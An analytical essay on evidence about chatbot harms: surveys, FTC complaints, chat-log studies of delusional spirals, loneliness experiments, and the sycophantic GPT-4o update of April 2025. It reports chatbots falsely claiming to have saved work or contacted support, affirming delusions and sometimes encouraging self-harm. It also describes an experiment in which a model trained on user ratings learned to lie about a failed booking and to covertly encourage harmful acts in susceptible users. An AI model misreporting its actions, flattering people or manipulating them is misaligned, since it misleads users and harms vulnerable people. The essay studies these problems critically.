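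People can also suffer harm without noticing it. Suppose Nadia used to phone her sister whenever she had a question about the business, and now asks a chatbot instead. She calls her sister less often and grows lonelier, but every answer from the chatbot is useful, so she has no complaint to give a pollster. Someone would have to know how lonely she would have been without the chatbot to find out whether it had harmed her.

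### Survey answers about harm

A survey can estimate how many people say they were harmed, but it can't establish what happened to them. In the Elon survey, the 17% who reported harm were about 40 people, and half of them said it had happened "not very often". The figure also combines emotional and physical harm.

In the other half of the sample, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information. A mistake does no harm if the user catches it in time. Elon asked different people about mistakes and about health, so nobody can tell from its survey how often a mistake affected a user's health.

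In May 2026, Rainie and Husser asked companion users how they felt after using AI. Most (77%) said they often or sometimes felt better, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. These were separate questions, so the same person could report both, and the 16% doesn't measure how many people AI harms more than it helps.

How people feel just after a conversation is also a poor measure of harm. Nadia might feel worse after learning that her sales forecast is far too high, even though the news keeps her from ordering too much stock. Someone who has stopped taking necessary medication might feel much better after a chatbot praises the decision.

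In the same survey, 15% of companion users, or about 4% of adult internet users (0.27 × 0.15), said AI makes them feel less in touch with reality. Some of them may be describing the beginnings of a delusion. But two-thirds of companion users had used AI for entertainment, and someone who had spent an evening in a role-played fantasy could give the same answer without being distressed.

### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

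Complaints, by contrast, give details but no rate. Elon's 17% of users would be about 9% of American adults, or more than 20 million people. Yet the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. If that number doubled, it could easily be because more people had heard they could complain.

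Many of the 93 complaints had nothing to do with mental health. People complained that they couldn't cancel a subscription, or that a fake ChatGPT site had cheated them. One person followed ChatGPT's instructions for feeding a puppy, and the dog became ill. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints in an FTC database against AI companies including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Their subjects included deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content.

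A few complaints are much more serious. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven in which people alleged that a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him to stop his medication and calling his parents dangerous. She went to the FTC after failing to find a phone number for OpenAI. A Virginia resident in their sixties described weeks of conversations about murder investigations and assassination plots, after which they stayed awake for more than 24 hours in fear of being killed.

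A complaint from Pennsylvania would be the easiest to check. A chronically ill user had spent many hours writing with ChatGPT, then asked it to save the work. The complaint says ChatGPT replied that it had saved everything and was contacting human support every hour, but had done neither. The user lost the writing and reported dangerously high blood pressure while waiting for help. A record of the conversation would show whether ChatGPT made those claims, but not whether they raised the user's blood pressure.

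Gizmodo couldn't verify any of these accounts because the FTC had removed the names. Some complainants may also have been unwell when they wrote. One accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint", which is hard to believe but may be good evidence that the person was in distress.

Two complainants cited statements by ChatGPT. In one, it said that it put the brand before customers' well-being, and in the other, it said that its makers had programmed it to deceive. These statements are very weak evidence, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will often agree with an accusation too.

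### Chat logs from people who became deluded

Chat logs avoid some of these problems because they record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot conversations had fed delusions, which are beliefs that don't change when the evidence contradicts them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

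Moore and colleagues recruited some participants through a survey advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists had already written about several of the cases. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion.

After reading samples of the logs, the team listed 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They used a version of Google's Gemini to label the behaviours in every message, based on that message and the three before it. On a test set of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of human readers 78% of the time. The labels were much less reliable for some behaviours than for others, so the percentages are approximate.

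In 37.5% of their messages, chatbots said the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. One chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of messages, chatbots presented themselves as conscious or having feelings. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

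The paper's broader figure for sycophancy is less useful. The paper gives it as over 70% of chatbot messages in one place and over 80% in another, and it includes messages that merely summarise what the user has just said, which good therapists also do.

Chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 17% of the 82 messages about violence towards others. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart. One passage gives that figure as 17%, probably because it was confused with the share of messages after which the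 chatbot discouraged violence.

These findings can't show how common delusional spirals are. All 19 people were in the study because they or their families had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that didn't show delusions.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that grand praise made these users deluded. A fair comparison would be with people who discussed their theories of physics with a chatbot for just as long and stayed well, not with people who asked about recipes or spreadsheets, who surely receive such praise much less often. If the people who stayed well had received as much praise, the praise alone could hardly explain why the 19 users became ill.

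### How often conversations with Claude distort beliefs or actions

Anthropic has access to ordinary conversations, which Moore and colleagues lacked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to make judgements or take actions that don't fit their own values, but they don't count the loss of a skill by itself.

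A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower someone. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". In those it rated moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
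|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Claude mostly agreed with false suspicions that users already had, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling, and seldom invented false beliefs itself. Distorted actions usually involved messages that Claude had written for users to send to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Some users sent them and immediately expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

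The risk varied greatly with the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of the total.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at Claude's low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Their rates, like Anthropic's figures on sycophancy, are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with Elon's 17% of people.

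These rates are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as agreement. They probably undercounted signs of actual distortion, because someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. They also saw only one conversation at a time, and two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, whose product they were assessing.

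### How users rated those conversations

Users can give a conversation with Claude a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted against their own values.

Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see such conversations in the moment and how they see them afterwards. That may well be right, but the ratings don't quite show it, because they come from different conversations and nobody asked the same users to rate a conversation again later. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, since researchers identified many of the harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret something are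 unlikely to press thumbs up.

Users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations more favourably than average, even when they seemed to have acted on the beliefs. Most expressed no regret, though some had ended relationships or lost money. Many would presumably have told a pollster that a chatbot had not hurt them, because people who are deluded don't recognise their delusions. Surveys are therefore likely to miss some of the worst harm.

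The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that Claude or its users had changed, or only that different people were rating conversations. For example, as models make fewer simple errors, fewer users may rate failed code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings.

### Whether the chatbot caused the delusion

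Many things besides chatbots can trigger psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata lists drug use, trauma, lack of sleep, fever and schizophrenia in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Some of these could also make a person spend more time with a chatbot. For example, someone who can't sleep has more time to use one at night, when few friends are awake to talk.

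Delusions have also long involved technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work about patients who believed in an "influencing machine", sometimes with invisible wires running to their beds. A patient today might have delusions about ChatGPT simply because people talk about it so much. But chatbots can answer, unlike the influencing machine, and when users told Claude that they were under surveillance, some of its replies included "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

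A chatbot can also harm someone by worsening a problem it did not cause. Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot agrees. Lack of sleep may have started the delusion, and the chatbot's agreement may have prolonged it.

Researchers can't ethically settle this by assigning people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that encourages them, but they have run experiments on milder harms, especially loneliness.

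### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, so a survey that finds heavy users lonelier than others doesn't show that chatbots made them lonely. To examine which comes first, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, questioned more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution.

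Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their well-being at the end. Those who were still using them intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots were displacing human company. However, they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

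### What randomised experiments show

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Because assignment was random, the results can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to talk to chatbots more. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment involved 12,365 people and that participants nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

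So the same person can feel relief and also be harmed. Someone in this experiment could truthfully have told Elon that she felt better after talking to AI and still have been lonelier at the end of the month. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot similarly made people feel good but left them less satisfied with their real social lives.

Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, so that people feel less like going out. If so, writing about problems in a daily diary might have had some of the same effect, but the French control group did nothing comparable. In a smaller trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a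 journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but the announcement doesn't report that it made anyone lonelier.

Most people don't have a personal conversation with AI every day, so the French result may not apply to them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied more typical use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main assistants in their browsers. Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This effect is small. If the groups had started out alike, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the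 time.

People who gave up AI for two weeks also reported meeting more people in person, and 8% said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state and wider well-being didn't measurably change, so few of them would have had reason to tell a pollster that ChatGPT had been hurting them. However, participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have made an effort to see people because they expected to miss the chatbot.

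Chatbots don't always increase loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the well-being app that had used no manipulative tactics when users said goodbye. Students became less lonely over the semester whether or not they had the app, but those with it improved faster.

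## Whether the reports point to design for engagement

When users complained about ChatGPT's flattery in spring 2025, Fortune wrote that OpenAI had probably caused it by trying to optimise the chatbot for engagement. Spelled out, the argument behind that judgement is:

1. Users report that chatbots flatter them and try to keep them talking.
2. Chatbots really do behave this way.
3. They behave this way because companies train them on users' approval.
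4. Companies train them on approval because approval and return visits make money.
5. So users' reports are evidence that companies design chatbots to hold people's attention.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, because training a model to please people isn't the same as designing it to hold their attention. A developer who wanted to hold Nadia's attention might time her sessions and reward the model for whatever kept her typing, such as promising one more pricing secret.

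A company can also combine the two by training several versions on approval, then releasing the one that brings the most people back the next day. Return visits then determine which version Nadia gets, even though training never rewarded any version for keeping her in the app.

### What users report and what chatbots do

In Elon's surveys, 23% of chatbot users had felt flattered, and 35% of companion users said AI agrees with them too much. The only result about holding users' attention is that 27% of companion users said AI seems to want to keep them talking. That answer is partly a guess about motive. When a chatbot ends a reply by offering to draft an email, for example, the user can't tell whether anyone meant the offer to prolong the session.

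There is good evidence that chatbots flatter people. In tests, models endorsed users' actions far more often than other people did, and Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought such guidance. The evidence that chatbots try to stop people leaving comes mainly from the study of how companion apps reply to goodbyes, and that study didn't test ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

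### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery caused by users' approval is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

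The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

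OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of its published guidelines for models. OpenAI trusted the users' response and went ahead with the launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

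Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that return visits influenced which version OpenAI released. The company had tested several candidates on users. Four employees said that people preferred the answers of one, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

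So approval helped shape the model, and OpenAI probably chose it partly because of return visits. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the Times investigation describes a reward for longer conversations. HH's tendency to keep conversations going may have come from the same ratings as its praise, since a follow-up question can make a chatbot seem attentive.

OpenAI's explanation is credible because it reflects badly on the company and comes from people who could examine the training. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it called the explanation an early assessment. A better test would have been to retrain the model without the thumbs ratings and change nothing else, but OpenAI's statements don't mention such a test.

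The update can't explain the results of Elon's first survey, which took place three months earlier, but users' preferences were already shaping GPT-4o by then. The blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning on OpenAI's internal tests, yet the finished model was very popular. Some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

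Withdrawing the update didn't end the flattery either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, one of those Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it didn't go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Earlier experiments on training for approval

Researchers had described the risk well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. In existing collections of human ratings, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher.

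Training on approval can also teach a model to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

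In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests often showed little or no increase in sycophancy. If a real chatbot did this, so few of its users would have anything to report that a survey would barely detect it.

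These users were simulated, and the researchers admit that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, so the experiment shows only what can happen. But they never rewarded the model for keeping users talking, so users can report manipulation, as they can flattery, even when a developer trained the chatbot only to please them.

### Sycophancy that users' approval doesn't explain

Some sycophancy appears before any training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from successive stages of training, on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a wrong suggested answer. Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, leaned towards the suggestion. They leaned further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong.

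Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers, but later versions gave them up much more often. The increase began when the models were trained to imitate example answers, before they were trained on preferences. Preference training then made giving in less common in one family of models and more common in another.

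The models were fairly small and their answers were single letters, so these results may not apply to ChatGPT. Approval could also have had an indirect effect. OpenAI says its own example answers come from people or existing models, and preference training may already have shaped those models.

Automated graders are another possible source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI grader whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. But a company could evidently make a chatbot more sycophantic by telling an AI grader to emphasise supportiveness,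 without collecting ratings or caring how long people stay.

Training on users' approval is one of several causes of sycophancy. It was probably an important one in GPT-4o, but a Gemini or Claude user's report of being flattered can't show that such training was an important cause in those models too.

### What companies gain from approval and return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention". OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spent than about whether they did what they came for. But it also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

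Return visits are an ambiguous sign of a chatbot's usefulness. A user might come back because it found a real error in her forecast or because it flatters her in a way nobody else does, and a count of return visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that the company cares a great deal about its number of daily users. After it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff in October 2025 that the new version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

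*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Those signals include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The ratings had also increased daily use, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Altman thought OpenAI had since dealt with the worst effects.

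This is the best evidence that OpenAI trains its models on user approval partly because answers that users like bring them back. It comes largely from internal memos and unnamed employees, and it doesn't cover Google or Anthropic.

A company might also want users' approval for the prestige of ranking first, without caring how long anyone chats. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, leaned towards validating answers by 7.8 percentage points when the stakes for the user were low and by 16.3 when they were high.

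A company's gain from people's attention depends on how it charges them. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, and it lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. According to its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI bills by views or clicks, so a longer conversation can earn it more.

According to Communicate, OpenAI says its advertising system is separate from the model and doesn't influence the model's answers. That addresses the concern that sponsors could buy recommendations, but even a separate system can earn more when people talk for longer. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the commercial incentives. Advertising probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's flattery, though, because OpenAI was still postponing its advertising plans in December 2025.

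Subscriptions create a different incentive, because the company gains when users renew. It has reason to make them like the chatbot or rely on it, but little reason to prolong each session. A subscriber who chats for four hours a day pays the same flat monthly fee as one who asks two questions, and costs more to serve. OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers and missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

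Business customers further weaken the incentive to design for engagement, because a firm that pays for working code wants it quickly. Calcalist reported in 2026 that OpenAI planned to shift its focus from the consumer market towards coding tools and business customers.

Companion apps have the most to gain from users' attachment, since attachment is much of what they sell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one of them, Replika, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Replika ran on OpenAI's technology at the time, and the two companies later stopped working together after a debate among OpenAI's staff. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

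### Other explanations for the reports

Some people like being praised. *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (Caddy, 2026) quotes one who said, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". Design for engagement is therefore less necessary to explain the flattery, because a company could end up with the same chatbot simply by giving people the answers they liked.

Politeness in the training text may also contribute. People often agree with each other in writing, and a model that learns to predict their writing could pick up the habit. The experiment by Yao and colleagues gives this limited support. Base models leaned towards users' suggestions, but mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation, so much of their leaning came from seeing the answer named. If politeness were the main cause, base models should also have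 given in readily when the user objected, but most didn't.

Users also influence the answers they get. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of personal guidance conversations in which people pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. Pushback was more common in conversations about relationships (21%) than in other areas (15% on average), but this would explain little of the 25% sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If pushback raises the rate by 9 points whatever the subject, 6 more conversations with pushback in every 100 would raise it by only about half a point (0.06 × 9).

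Earlier messages can also make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose when a model had just read a conversation that revealed someone's personality and views, even if that person wasn't the user. A long text without personal details slightly reduced it. Users can therefore trigger sycophancy without asking for it, but how strongly a model reacts depends on its training.

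General distrust of technology companies could also inflate the reports. Someone who thinks social media apps are designed to keep her scrolling may assume that a chatbot is designed to keep her talking. But if distrust explained most of these answers, people who use AI least should give them most often, because distrust is a reason to avoid AI. In Elon's 2026 survey, light users were the least likely to say that AI wants to keep them talking (20%, compared with 27–29% of others). There were only about 80 light users, so the difference could be chance. Pollsters could test whether distrust explains the answers by asking the same people how much they trust technology companies.

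Reports of flattery are therefore reasonable evidence that companies have trained chatbots to please, especially ChatGPT, since OpenAI has described the training. They are weak evidence that companies designed chatbots to hold attention, because a company that wasn't trying to do so could receive nearly the same complaints. Reports that chatbots kept users talking are more relevant, but they rely on users' guesses about motive. The case against OpenAI rests more on its memos and its choice of HH than on what users told pollsters.

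### Protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o

Many users wanted the flattering model back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, and Platformer reported a huge backlash. Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, then announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), people protested again, partly because they found the newest model, GPT-5.2, cold by comparison.

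By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT daily in spring 2025, so the true number may have been several times higher. These figures leave out people who liked the old model's tone but didn't bother to select it.

The protests over GPT-4o's removal are evidence against the idea that companies impose flattery on unwilling users. They don't show that the model was good for the people who missed it, or that OpenAI hadn't designed it to hold their attention. People would also have been upset to lose a model built to create attachment.

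OpenAI's decision to remove the model is more informative, because a company that cared only about engagement would probably have kept a model that people were so attached to. But OpenAI had other reasons to retire it, including wrongful death lawsuits. It also responded to the complaints about GPT-5 by letting customers choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid".

### Measures against sycophancy

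Companies have also worked to make their models less sycophantic. To improve relationship advice in Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people push back. Claude gave two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The rewards were therefore based on those principles rather than on users' approval.

Anthropic then took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the previous replies. On this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The test is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said. But it may also favour new models, since Anthropic chose conversations in which older ones had failed. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement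 came from the new training, because much else changes between models.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when users' responses looked good. It also said it would give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That could reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward dependence if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people come back.

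Developers can also change the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. In Nadia's case, the model had one warm answer and one critical one, and raters' preferences had given the warm one a score 0.41 higher. The formula then gives a penalty of 0.41, which cancels the advantage exactly. However hard the developer pushed towards high scores, the model would give each answer half the time, as it did before training. In practice, the difficulty is detecting agreement reliably, because a model can endorse a belief just by leaving something out.

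These efforts show that companies limit how far they pursue users' approval. The companies may still care about engagement, since reducing flattery can also be good for business. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH, and some might have left. Anthropic does much of its business in coding and with companies, where a chatbot that approves of bad work is a poor product.

### Why laziness and cheating don't follow

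Even proof that companies design chatbots to hold attention would explain little about why 50% of users had felt lazy or 35% had felt like cheats. A chatbot that never praised anyone could still write Nadia's forecast and leave her feeling lazy and dishonest.

Designing a chatbot to hold attention could even make users feel less lazy. People feel lazy when a chatbot finishes their work quickly, and someone who gets a forecast in 30 seconds may close the app soon after. A chatbot designed to keep them there longer could ask questions and have them build the forecast step by step.

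The fear of becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers, which 33% reported, is a less clear sign of design for engagement. A user who feels unable to write an email without a chatbot will come back every day, which benefits a company that measures its success by return visits. But she could become just as dependent on a chatbot trained only to write good emails.

### Comparisons that would test the argument

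OpenAI could ask users who test new versions before launch whether, in the past week, ChatGPT had flattered them, tried to keep them talking or left them feeling lazy. If OpenAI randomly assigned these users to two versions that differed only in whether their training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, any difference in the answers beyond chance would come from the use of those ratings.

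The groups wouldn't need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reports of flattery from 23% to 18%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.23 × 0.77 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.05² ≈ 1,020 people.

A further experiment could separate the effects of selecting a chatbot for pleasing people from those of selecting it for holding their attention. OpenAI could pick the candidate version with the best ratings and the one with the most return visits, then randomly assign new users to one or the other. If users of the second version more often said that it tried to keep them talking, selection by return visits would be a likely cause. The table shows the effect each change should have if the argument is right.

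| Change | Reports of flattery | Reports of being kept talking | Reports of laziness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without users' ratings | Fall | Fall if users had rewarded follow-up questions | Little change |
| Choosing versions without counting return visits | Fall if flattery had brought people back | Fall | Little change |
| Making the model better at finishing tasks | Little change | Little change | Probably rise |

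Researchers outside the companies could ask the same people about their past week of chatbot use just before and just after a model changes. News coverage could distort the results. After the April 2025 update, for example, some people may have noticed ChatGPT's flattery only because they had read about it.

Comparing products is harder because their users differ. ChatGPT users who pay to avoid ads may be busier or more enthusiastic than those who don't, and people who choose Claude may want different things from people who choose Replika. If OpenAI introduced ads in some countries before others, researchers could check whether reports of being kept talking rose more in the countries with ads.
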